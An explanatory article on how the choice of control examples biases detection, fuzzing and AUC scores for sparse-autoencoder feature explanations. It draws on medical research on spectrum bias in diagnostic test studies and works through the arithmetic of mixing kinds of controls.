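# How the choice of control set biases feature explanation scores

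## What a feature explanation is and how it is scored

A feature explanation is a short description, in ordinary language, of when one internal unit of an AI model becomes active, such as "words related to American football positions." Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, now generate millions of these explanations. People can't check that many by hand, so researchers use a language model to score them. The language model receives an explanation and a batch of text excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the unit. The more often it is right, the higher the explanation's score. The batch must include excerpts that don't activate the unit, called controls, because otherwise a model that answered "yes" every time would always be right. The score depends on which controls the evaluator chooses.

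### Features and their explanations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Interpreting individual neurons mostly fails because a single neuron tends to fire in several unrelated kinds of text. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a unit or direction inside the model whose activation they can measure on any text. Researchers usually get features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands.

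Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, give the basic form. For a token with activations $x$,

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The first step, the encoder, produces $h$, which has one entry per feature; ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild $x$ from $h$, with each active feature adding its own fixed direction in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

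$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1,$$

so the SAE has to rebuild its input accurately while keeping the sum of the activations small, and most entries of $h$ end up at zero. (Some newer designs instead keep a fixed number of entries per token.) In one SAE that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, examined, a few dozen features out of about 131,000 are active on an average token.

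Nothing in that objective refers to meaning, so the features come without labels. To label them, Paulo and colleagues ran models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed a language model, the explainer, 40 activating examples (excerpts on which the feature fires). Each example was 32 tokens long, with markers around the firing tokens and their activation strengths listed at the end. They asked the explainer to describe concisely what the examples had in common. At their prices, a million explanations cost about $200.

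A feature's explanation, and therefore its score, depends on which examples the explainer is given. One feature fires on "buffer" and more weakly on words such as "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the strongest activations, it described buffers as things that separate or protect, and a judge using that description classified 74% of test excerpts correctly. When it was given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it also mentioned the other words, and the judge's accuracy rose to 93%. For a feature about food, the explainer no longer identified the pattern when given the wider sample, and accuracy fell from 89% to 54%.

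In both cases the explainer saw only text on which the feature fires. It had no evidence of where the feature does not fire, so it could easily write a description that is too broad. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature description as a hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Non-activating text is introduced afterwards, when the description is tested.

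### Scoring one explanation

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a feature that fires on text about going back. In the recorded activations, it fires in "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", but not in "frozen pizzas, snacks". The explainer used the activating examples to describe the feature as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

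The evaluator then builds a test from excerpts the explainer has not seen. Some are new activating examples, such as "We needed to go back to". The rest are controls, excerpts on which the feature does not fire. The control set consists of all the controls used for one score and the rule for drawing them. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating examples per feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating ones.

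The judge, a language model, then reads the explanation and predicts whether the feature fires on a given excerpt. In this pipeline, it receives five excerpts at a time, shuffled and without markers, and returns a list of ones and zeros, which the evaluator compares with the recorded activations. The detection score measures how well the judge tells activating examples from controls, given only the explanation.

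A low score can come from a bad explanation, a weak judge, or a feature that has no short description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to explanation-based scores partly because they don't separate these causes.

There are several ways to turn the judge's answers into one number. Suppose the judge also states how confident it is that the feature fires, and that its answers on 10 activating examples and 10 controls come out like this (the numbers are invented):

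| Judge's confidence that the feature fires | Answer | Activating examples | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 6 | 1 |
| 70% | yes | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | no | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | no | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 |

*Sensitivity*, which machine learning papers call recall, is the share of activating examples that the judge marks as activating, here 9 of 10, or 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of controls that the judge marks as non-activating, here 7 of 10, or 0.70. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, 0.80. *Precision* is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are correct, here 9 of 12, or 0.75.

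Test sets often contain unequal numbers of activating examples and controls, and balanced accuracy corrects for this. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind an early version of this pipeline, used 50 activating examples and 20 controls per feature. A judge that labeled every example as activating would be right 71% of the time on that set. SAEBench uses 4 activating examples and 10 controls, so a judge that labeled every example as non-activating would also be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives both useless judges a score of 0.50.

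The last metric, *AUC* (the area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC), needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no". It is the probability that the judge ranks a random activating example above a random control, with ties counted as half. The table has 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs. Each of the six activating examples at 90% ranks above nine controls and ties with one, adding 6 × 9.5 = 57 to the total. The three at 70% each rank above seven and tie with two, adding 3 × 8 = 24. The one at 30% ranks above four and ties with three, adding 5.5. The total is 86.5 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.865, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the judge answers only "yes" or "no", the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, which is 0.80 here.

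Of these five numbers, only sensitivity takes nothing from the controls column.

### Other scoring methods and their controls

Detection is a fairly recent method. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an older one, simulation, for single neurons. In simulation, a language model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. OpenAI, where the work took place, published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of its model GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

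In simulation scoring, the tokens on which the neuron or feature is inactive serve as controls, and most of them come from the same excerpts as the tokens on which it activates. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied simulation to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They scored each feature on five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, and even the random ones had to contain some variation in the feature's activation. They justified the mixture on the grounds that 640 tokens of purely random text would seldom contain a strong activation. Scores on random fragments alone were significantly lower, so the choice of text affected the score even without a separate control set.

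Detection replaced token-by-token simulation largely to save money. The judge reads a whole excerpt and answers yes or no to whether the feature fires on it. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $588 per 100,000 features, against $18,700 for simulation with the same judge. The controls are excerpts on which the feature does not fire, chosen at random in most protocols.

In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge says whether the marks are right. The control is a wrongly marked token. EleutherAI's first version put the wrong marks inside activating examples, on tokens where the feature is inactive, so the judge could not rely on the excerpt's topic to spot them. Other implementations of fuzzing put the wrong marks in non-activating excerpts, which is a different and probably easier test.

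Wrong marks can also be recognisable by their number. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reconstructed the marks for 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the controls and 1.9 in the activating examples. A rule based only on the number of marks, and given how many the controls carry, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language-model judges, which had the explanation, reached 0.838. Chen found no sign that the two judges were following the count. Still, a score of 0.84 is hard to take as evidence for an explanation when a rule that doesn't use the explanation does better on the same items.

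Embedding scoring ranks excerpts by their similarity to the explanation instead of using a judge's verdict. A small model converts the explanation and each excerpt into vectors for this comparison, and the score is the AUC of the ranking. The controls are random non-activating excerpts, as in the usual form of detection. This is the cheapest of the methods, at about $50 per 100,000 features.

Surprisal scoring starts from the idea that a good explanation should make activating text easier to predict. For an excerpt $x$ and an explanation $z$, the evaluator computes

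$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the excerpt and $\tilde{z}$ is a filler description, "Various unrelated sentences". This gain should be larger on activating examples than on controls, which are again non-activating excerpts, and the AUC measures how consistently it is.

The scoring methods agree only in part. Over 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing, 0.44 with detection, and 0.15 with surprisal. For example, one feature's explanation describes web addresses that contain query parameters, and it scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge is shown either a marked link or marked text that is most likely not a link, and the explanation makes these easy to tell apart. In simulation, the judge has to work out which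 parts of the address activate the feature, and the explanation doesn't distinguish them from neighboring tokens in the same link that don't.

### What the evaluator decides

The same thing can happen within a single method. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a case from early work on simulation, in which a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every "stop" still earned a high score. Suppose the same explanation is scored by detection, with a judge that applies it literally. Sensitivity is 1.0 because every activating example contains "stop". Ten controls drawn at random from ordinary text will probably not contain the word, in which case specificity and balanced accuracy are also 1.0. If the controls are instead ten excerpts about bus stops and stop signs, specificity drops to zero and balanced accuracy to 0.50,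 which is chance level, even though the feature, explanation and judge are unchanged.

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank evidence for an explanation roughly by how hard the controls are. They count a label based only on selected activating examples as weakly supported, correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate support, and tests with hard negatives and counterexamples as stronger support. But a score from hard controls doesn't show how well an explanation does on ordinary text. The score of 0.50 applies to excerpts chosen for containing the word "stop", while most text is very different from those excerpts and rarely mentions bus stops.

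This matters mainly because researchers use the scores to rank, as well as to discard hopeless explanations. Karvonen and colleagues include a detection-style score among the measures on which they compare more than 200 SAEs. Paulo and colleagues use detection and fuzzing to decide which explainer model to prefer and which examples to show it. The differences in such comparisons can be much smaller than the effects of how the explanations are produced and scored. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these affected scores more than SAE design did on all four scoring methods they tried. For detection on the larger of their two models, the corpus alone accounted for 50% of the variance and SAE design for 11%. They did not vary the kind of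 detection control, which was always random text.

Other evaluators vary the control set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 harder controls per feature to its random ones. These harder controls are excerpts on which a similar feature fires. The same explanation can therefore have two correctly computed detection scores that differ only because the evaluator chose different controls.

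## What medical test research found about choosing controls

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before anyone scored a feature explanation. A diagnostic test must distinguish people who have a disease from people who don't, and whoever evaluates the test decides which people to include. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* that a test can seem more accurate than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of people with the disease or people without it. They named two tests that looked promising at first but later disappointed doctors. One measures carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a blood protein that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer.

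### A cancer test that disappointed

Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett use the history of the CEA test as a warning to doctors in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Researchers first measured CEA in 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35 of them, a sensitivity of 0.97. Levels were much lower in normal people and in people with various other conditions, so the test seemed useful for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. Later studies included patients with earlier-stage bowel cancer and patients with other cancers or other gut disorders. The test was far less accurate in these studies, and doctors stopped using it to diagnose or screen for bowel cancer, keeping it only as one part of follow-up for patients already known to have the disease.

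A later review, *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers*, gives a pooled sensitivity of 0.53 and a pooled specificity of 0.86 for CEA in diagnosing colorectal cancer. Even these figures may be too high, since the reviewers judged that 40% of their 151 studies had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients. A more recent meta-analysis, *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, still lists as a limitation that some studies used healthy people as controls while others used patients with benign bowel disease.

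In the later CEA studies, the cancers were less advanced than in the first, which would lower sensitivity, and the people without bowel cancer had other illnesses, which would lower specificity. Only the second difference is a change of controls. Jaeschke and colleagues are referring to both when they write that "almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected."

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why this happens. Many diseases are a matter of degree. A person has diabetes, for instance, if their true fasting glucose is at or above a threshold, but a test estimates that value with some error. That error rarely changes the result for someone far from the threshold, but it can easily put someone close to it on the wrong side. A study that excludes people near the threshold therefore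 misses most of the wrong results.

One simulation modelled a disease that affects 20% of people. When everybody's true values formed a single bell curve, with many people near the threshold, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the values formed two well-separated humps, as they might if researchers took cases from a hospital and controls from the community, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

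Other false positives occur when a different condition sets off the test, since few biological markers are specific to one disease. B-type natriuretic peptide, which doctors measure to help diagnose heart failure, also rises in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. Healthy controls have none of these conditions, so testing them can't reveal this problem.

### Spectrum effect, spectrum bias and case mix

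A *spectrum effect* is a real difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity between kinds of case or control. One example comes from *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008), which analysed the cervical smears of 1,781 women. Every woman also had a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification), followed by a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. These served as the reference standard, the procedure whose results researchers treat as the truth when they judge a test. Some women had come for routine screening, and others had been referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. The researchers also knew which women tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer.

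| Group of women | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 2.3 |
| HPV negative | 1,244 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 9.3 |
| HPV positive | 537 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 4.0 |

Specificity was 0.94 in screening and 0.60 in the clinic. Part of this gap came from the people reading the smears, who knew each woman's history. When two pathologists reread the slides without that knowledge and settled their disagreements, specificity rose to 0.77 in the clinic and fell to 0.92 in screening. The rest of the gap is consistent with the HPV figures, because the virus alters cells, and a woman who carries it but has no lesion can still have an abnormal-looking smear.

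Each of these numbers is correct for the women it came from. *Spectrum bias* is the error of applying a score from one mix of cases and controls to another, such as quoting the clinic's specificity of 0.60 to a woman who comes for routine screening. In *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?* (2002), Mulherin and Miller proposed that researchers stop calling the variation in scores between groups a bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues agree, arguing that the variation is inherent in the test. Many medical papers still use "spectrum bias" and "spectrum effect" interchangeably.

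Elie and Coste define spectrum bias slightly differently. They speak of bias only if the groups differ in their likelihood ratios, because these determine what a doctor should conclude from a result. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Among the screened women, 70 had disease and 1,250 did not, so the odds before the test were 0.056. With the screening group's own ratio of 12.3, a positive smear raises the probability of disease to about 41%. The clinic's ratio of 2.3 would give about 12%, which is far too low for these women. In the routine readings, age affected sensitivity and specificity. But it had no clear effect on the likelihood ratios once the researchers took HPV and setting into account, so they count it as a spectrum effect without a spectrum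 bias.

*Case mix* is the composition of the examples in a study: which kinds are present and in what proportions. Willis, in *Spectrum bias*, an article for general practitioners, complains that studies tend to report a weighted average over a broad population, while a doctor needs to know how the test performs in the subgroup to which the patient belongs. The smear data show how much the weights matter. Of the women without disease, 1,250 came from screening and 176 from the clinic, so the specificity for all of them together is about 0.90. If the study had included equal numbers from each setting, it would have been 0.77, with no change in how anybody read a smear. (The same reasoning applies to AUC, with a little more algebra.)

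### One gate or two

How researchers recruit people largely determines the case mix. In *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005) distinguish two ways of recruiting. In a *one-gate design*, everyone enters the study under the same criteria, usually symptoms that make a doctor suspect the disease, and the researchers find out afterwards who has it. In a *two-gate design*, the researchers recruit people with the disease under one set of criteria and people without it under another. The first CEA study looks like a two-gate study, because it used patients with known advanced cancer and separate comparison groups.

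These names have been used inconsistently. Olsen, Zhelev and colleagues (2019), in *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance*, reviewed 17 pieces of guidance from the British health body NICE, along with the supporting evidence reports, and found 53 different labels for study designs. One report used "single-gate" for studies that recruited only patients who had the disease, nearly the opposite of the term's original meaning. It is safer to check where a study's controls came from than to rely on its label.

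The second gate can raise or lower specificity. If it admits only healthy people, the test produces fewer false positives than it would among patients suspected of having the disease, some of whom have other illnesses that also cause positive results. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call such controls "the healthiest of the healthy". The corresponding cases, "the sickest of the sick", inflate sensitivity. They add that the same design can inflate the measured performance of AI systems that read medical images, because it leaves out conditions that resemble the disease.

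Researchers can also fill the second gate with patients who have similar symptoms but a different diagnosis. Holtman, Berger and colleagues point out in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations* that specificity may then be too high or too low, depending on the diagnosis. If the other disease produces test values like those of the target disease, specificity will be lower than in ordinary practice, where only some of the patients without the target disease have that other disease. They conclude that this specificity can't be applied to routine care, although doctors can use it to judge how likely the test is to mislead them about that group of patients.

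Choosing cases and controls after their disease status is known does not by itself bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, using data from 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. All of the patients had an ultrasound examination as the reference standard, and 289 had a clot. To simulate having less data, the researchers kept all 289 cases, drew a random sample of the 1,006 patients without a clot, and calculated the accuracy of a blood test called D-dimer. They repeated the draw 100 times at each of four sample sizes.

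On average, the samples gave the same accuracy as the full group. Among patients without a clot, about 62% had an abnormal D-dimer result in the full data, compared with 61% in the samples with one control per case. The specificity of 0.38 is poor, but it is correct for people who see a doctor about a painful, swollen leg. Discarding most of the controls did not bias this estimate because the remaining controls came from the same group of patients with a suspected clot.

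Precision, here the share of abnormal results that come from patients who have a clot, did need a correction because it depends on the ratio of cases to controls, which the researchers had set themselves. Among 289 cases and 289 controls, 271 cases and about 178 controls had an abnormal result, for an uncorrected precision of 0.60. But each sampled control represents about 3.5 patients in the full group, and counting each control that many times gives the true figure of 0.30.

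### How large the effect is

Examples like CEA might be extreme, so two research groups tried to measure the average effect over many tests. They needed one number for accuracy and used the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

$$\mathrm{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}.$$

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease divided by the same odds in someone without it. A useless test has a ratio of 1. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has a ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. To measure how a feature of study design affects results, researchers divide the diagnostic odds ratio in studies that have the feature by the ratio in studies of the same test that don't. The result is the *relative diagnostic odds ratio*, and a value above 1 means the feature makes tests look better.

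Lijmer and colleagues published the first of these analyses in 1999, and Pavlou and colleagues still cite it as evidence against separate control groups. It covers 184 studies that evaluated 218 tests. Studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of a clinical population. This was the largest effect reported in the analysis, followed by 2.2 for using different reference standards for positive and negative results.

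Odds ratios exaggerate differences between good tests, so a factor of three is a smaller difference than it sounds. The test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has an odds ratio of 16, and multiplying that by 3.0 gives 48. If sensitivity and specificity are still equal, each must have odds of √48, or about 6.9, which corresponds to 0.87. If the whole increase comes from easier controls, sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity rises to 0.92. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.80 to about 0.87 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. An increase of that size could easily reverse the order of two tests that researchers had evaluated in different ways, though it wouldn't turn a useless test into a good one.

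Rutjes and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger scale in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), with 31 meta-analyses containing 487 studies. None of the meta-analyses overlapped with those of Lijmer and colleagues. For the most extreme two-gate design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls, Rutjes and colleagues estimated a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9 (95% interval 0.6 to 37.3).

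The table below gives the two estimates and one in the opposite direction from the 2006 analysis. The last column shows the result of applying each estimate to a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, assuming the two stay equal.

| Study design | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate control group (1999) | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89) |
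| Severe cases and healthy controls (2006) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 0.90 (0.76 to 0.96) |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test (2006) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.79) |

The interval for studies comparing severe cases with healthy controls is wide enough to include no effect, and even a modest effect in the opposite direction. Only five of the 487 studies used this design, and they belonged to two meta-analyses. The design severely inflated accuracy in one, on a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection, but made much less difference in the other, on a short questionnaire about drinking. Holtman and colleagues write that two-gate studies may overestimate the diagnostic odds ratio by an average factor of five, but five studies are too few to support that figure with much confidence. The 1999 estimate is a better guide to the typical size of the effect,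 while the 2006 estimate mainly shows that the size varies from test to test.

Selection can also make a test look worse, as the third row of the table shows. Rutjes and colleagues suspect that when doctors decide whom to refer, they treat the obvious cases without the test and don't refer patients who are obviously well. The remaining patients are the doubtful cases, and the test performs worse on them than it would on everyone with the same symptoms.

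All of these estimates compare different studies, which can differ in more than their choice of controls. The 2006 analysis adjusted for several other design features, but poor reporting limited which ones it could include. Neither analysis compared results for the same test and the same cases with different controls.

### Evidence in favor of two gates

The choice of controls does not always inflate a test's measured accuracy. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies of a test for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in tissue or pus from the spine. They judged that four of the studies had recruited controls whom nobody suspected of having the disease, and they repeated the analysis without those four to check for spectrum bias. Pooled sensitivity went from 0.77 to 0.80 and specificity from 1.00 to 0.99. The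 diagnostic odds ratio rose from 213 to 280, whereas it should have fallen if those controls had inflated the result.

I would expect the choice of controls to have little effect here, because the test detects tuberculosis DNA, which is absent from the other spinal infections and tumors that cause similar symptoms. Specificity was at least 0.96 in all nine studies, so there were few false positives for the choice of controls to affect. The comparison is also imperfect, because the reviewers' own list describes two of the four studies they dropped as studies of patients with suspected spinal tuberculosis, the group that a one-gate study would recruit. With five studies left, the interval for sensitivity is wide, from 0.59 to 0.92. The analysis is good evidence that using control groups caused little bias for this test, but weak evidence about tests that detect less specific signs.

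Two-gate studies are also useful when a disease is too rare for a one-gate study to be practical. Holtman and colleagues give the example of inflammatory bowel disease, which affects about 1% of the children who see a family doctor with chronic stomach or bowel complaints. A one-gate study of 6,146 such children would find about 61 cases. If the test picked up 49 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 90%. More than 6,000 children would have undergone both the test and the reference procedure to produce that imprecise estimate. Recruiting known cases separately is far cheaper. Sometimes a one-gate study isn't possible at all. *The diagnostic accuracy of the hand-held Raman spectrometer*, a study of a device for identifying malaria drugs, used two gates because the researchers had too few falsified drugs in their collection for the one-gate design they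 preferred.

Rutjes and colleagues accept two-gate designs early in a test's development, when the question is whether the test has any promise. An easy comparison makes sense at this stage because a test that can't tell severe disease from good health isn't worth studying further. To make a final judgment of how a test performs in practice, they want the groups to closely resemble the patients a one-gate study would have recruited.

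### What carries over to feature scoring

In feature scoring, the explanation and the judge together act as the diagnostic test. The other medical terms correspond as follows.

| Medical test study | Feature scoring |
|---|---|
| Reference standard | Recorded activation of the feature |
| Patient with the disease | Activating example |
| Severe case | Strongly activating example |
| Person without the disease | Control |
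| Healthy volunteer | Random control, in most cases |
| Patient with a disease that imitates the target | Near control |
| Patients on whom doctors will use the test | Target population |

The *target population* is the body of text that the score is meant to apply to. A *random control* is drawn at random from all non-activating text. A *near control* is chosen by the evaluator for its resemblance to the activating examples, using a rule that does not depend on the judge's answer. The explanation that covers every "stop" did well on random controls and failed on excerpts about bus stops. The results for CEA were similar, except that the cancers changed along with the controls. A *spectrum effect* is a difference in the judge's specificity between kinds of control, and *spectrum bias* arises when someone treats the score from one kind as the score for another.

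The tuberculosis result also has a counterpart in feature explanation scoring. Near controls shouldn't lower the score much if an explanation names exactly what a feature responds to and the judge applies it correctly. The choice of controls matters most for explanations that are roughly right, which are hard to tell from exact ones if all the controls are easy.

The factor of 3.0 is an average over medical tests, and there's no reason to expect the same average for explanations. The study designs also differ, mostly in ways that favor feature scoring.

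Medical researchers often don't know for certain who has the disease, and Ye and colleagues found that this mattered far more than the choice of control groups. When they counted only patients with a positive bacterial culture as having tuberculosis, pooled specificity fell from 1.00 to 0.62, probably because cultures miss many real infections, and the DNA test's correct detections of them are then counted as false positives. Evaluators of feature explanations don't have this problem because they can run the model on any excerpt and read the feature's exact activation, though they must still decide how much activation counts as firing.

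Controls are also easy to obtain and almost unlimited. Features are often as rare as the diseases that concern Holtman and colleagues. In the SAE that Paulo and colleagues examined, the average feature fires in at most about 1% of 32-token excerpts. But the evaluator has already recorded activations over millions of tokens, so they can take cases and controls from the same place even when a feature is rare. The only expensive step is having the judge read the examples. Biesheuvel and colleagues recommend their design for this situation, in which the reference standard is available for everybody and the test itself is expensive. Detection with random controls works in much the same way if the activating examples and the controls come from the same corpus. Specificity is then a fair estimate for non-activating text in that corpus, but precision needs a correction for the artificial ratio of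 activating examples to controls.

Because new controls are easy to get, evaluators can run a cleaner experiment than any in the medical literature. They can keep the feature, the explanation, the judge and the activating examples fixed, replace only the controls, and measure how much the score changes. They can also search through text, or write new text, until they find something that makes the explanation fail, whereas medical researchers have to work with the patients who exist.

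The analogy with medical tests is weakest on the target population. The patients who will receive a medical test determine which controls are appropriate. Healthy people are roughly the right controls for a screening test, but the wrong ones for a test that doctors will use on patients with stomach pain. A feature explanation has no comparable population to settle the choice, so it depends on the question. Someone who wants to predict where a feature fires in ordinary text should use random controls, even though these resemble the healthy volunteers that medical researchers distrust. Someone who wants to know whether a feature responds to "don't stop" or to the word "stop" in general will learn much more from excerpts about bus stops, even if they are rare in ordinary text.

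## How the control set changes each metric

Evaluators can use simple arithmetic to calculate how the control set affects a score if they sort the controls into kinds and know how well the judge does on each kind.

### Mixing kinds of control

Suppose a share $w_k$ of the controls is of kind $k$, and the judge's specificity on that kind alone is $\mathrm{Sp}_k$. Out of $n$ controls, $n w_k$ are of kind $k$, and the judge correctly marks $n w_k \mathrm{Sp}_k$ of those as non-activating. Adding up the kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

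$$\mathrm{Sp} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Sp}_k .$$

The specificity of 0.90 for all the women in the cervical smear study came from this calculation, with screening and the clinic as the two kinds. AUC follows the same rule. Draw one activating example and one control at random. With probability $w_k$ the control is of kind $k$, and the activating example then ranks above it with probability $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ (counting ties as half), so

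$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{AUC}_k .$$

Balanced accuracy is also a weighted average of this sort, because only its specificity half depends on the controls.

A weighted average can fall anywhere between its lowest and highest components, depending on the weights. If an explanation has an AUC of 0.95 on random controls and 0.65 on near controls, an evaluator who uses 20% near controls will report 0.89, and one who uses 80% will report 0.71. Dividing the controls more finely widens the range. If each control is treated as its own kind, a single false positive makes a specificity of zero possible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports results for its random and harder controls separately, so readers can work out the AUC for any mix of the two.

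Activating examples also come in kinds. If a share $v_j$ of them is of kind $j$, sensitivity is the sum of $v_j$ times the sensitivity on each kind, and AUC becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_j \sum_k v_j\, w_k\, \mathrm{AUC}_{jk},$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_{jk}$ compares activating examples of kind $j$ with controls of kind $k$. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give this formula for groups of people. In their data on criminal defendants, a model that predicted who would not commit a violent offence within two years had an AUC of 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. But it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white defendant who did with a probability of only 0.60, compared with 0.81 when the races were swapped. The two within-group figures give no hint of that difference, although the cross-group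 pairs count toward the overall AUC.

### A broad and a narrow explanation

EleutherAI uses a variant of the "stop" feature, which fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", to illustrate the two basic ways an explanation can be wrong. The broad explanation, "the word *stop*", also covers cases where the feature doesn't fire. A narrow explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", covers only cases where the feature fires but misses "won't stop".

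Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 excerpts contain "stop" and 1 of those 10 activates the feature. Suppose also that half of the activations follow "don't" and half follow "won't", and that the judge applies each explanation perfectly.

The broad explanation has a sensitivity of 1. Of the 9,999 excerpts that don't activate the feature, 9 contain "stop", and the judge gets only those wrong. On random controls, specificity is therefore 9,990 / 9,999, or about 0.9991, and balanced accuracy is about 0.9995. If every control contains "stop", specificity is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.50. With any control set, the narrow explanation has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75.

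| Share of controls containing "stop" | Broad explanation | Narrow explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (random controls) | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If $w$ is the share of controls that contain "stop", the broad explanation's balanced accuracy is $1 - w/2$. The broad explanation scores higher than the narrow one when $w$ is below one half, the same at one half, and lower above that. The choice of control set therefore determines which explanation scores higher, even with a perfect judge and unlimited data.

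The narrow explanation's score looks stable only because the activating examples have stayed the same. Its sensitivity is 1 on "don't stop" and 0 on "won't stop", so it depends on how many of each the evaluator includes. With yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy, and the formula for pairs covers both explanations:

| Activating example | Control | AUC, broad | AUC, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
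| "don't stop" | without "stop" | 1 | 1 |
| "don't stop" | with "stop" | 0.5 | 1 |
| "won't stop" | without "stop" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "won't stop" | with "stop" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If $v$ is the share of activating examples that contain "don't" and $w$ is the share of controls that contain "stop", the narrow explanation scores $(1+v)/2$, and the broad one scores higher when $v + w$ is less than 1. If 90% of the activating examples contain "don't", the narrow explanation scores 0.95, which is higher than the broad one's score when more than 10% of the controls contain "stop".

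An evaluator can make either explanation score higher because each does better in one row of the table. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, point out that when the two mixes can vary independently, the worst gap between two scores over all possible mixes is the gap in the worst single pair. A ranking of two explanations therefore holds whatever mixes the evaluator chooses, at least among the kinds considered, only if one explanation does at least as well as the other in every row.

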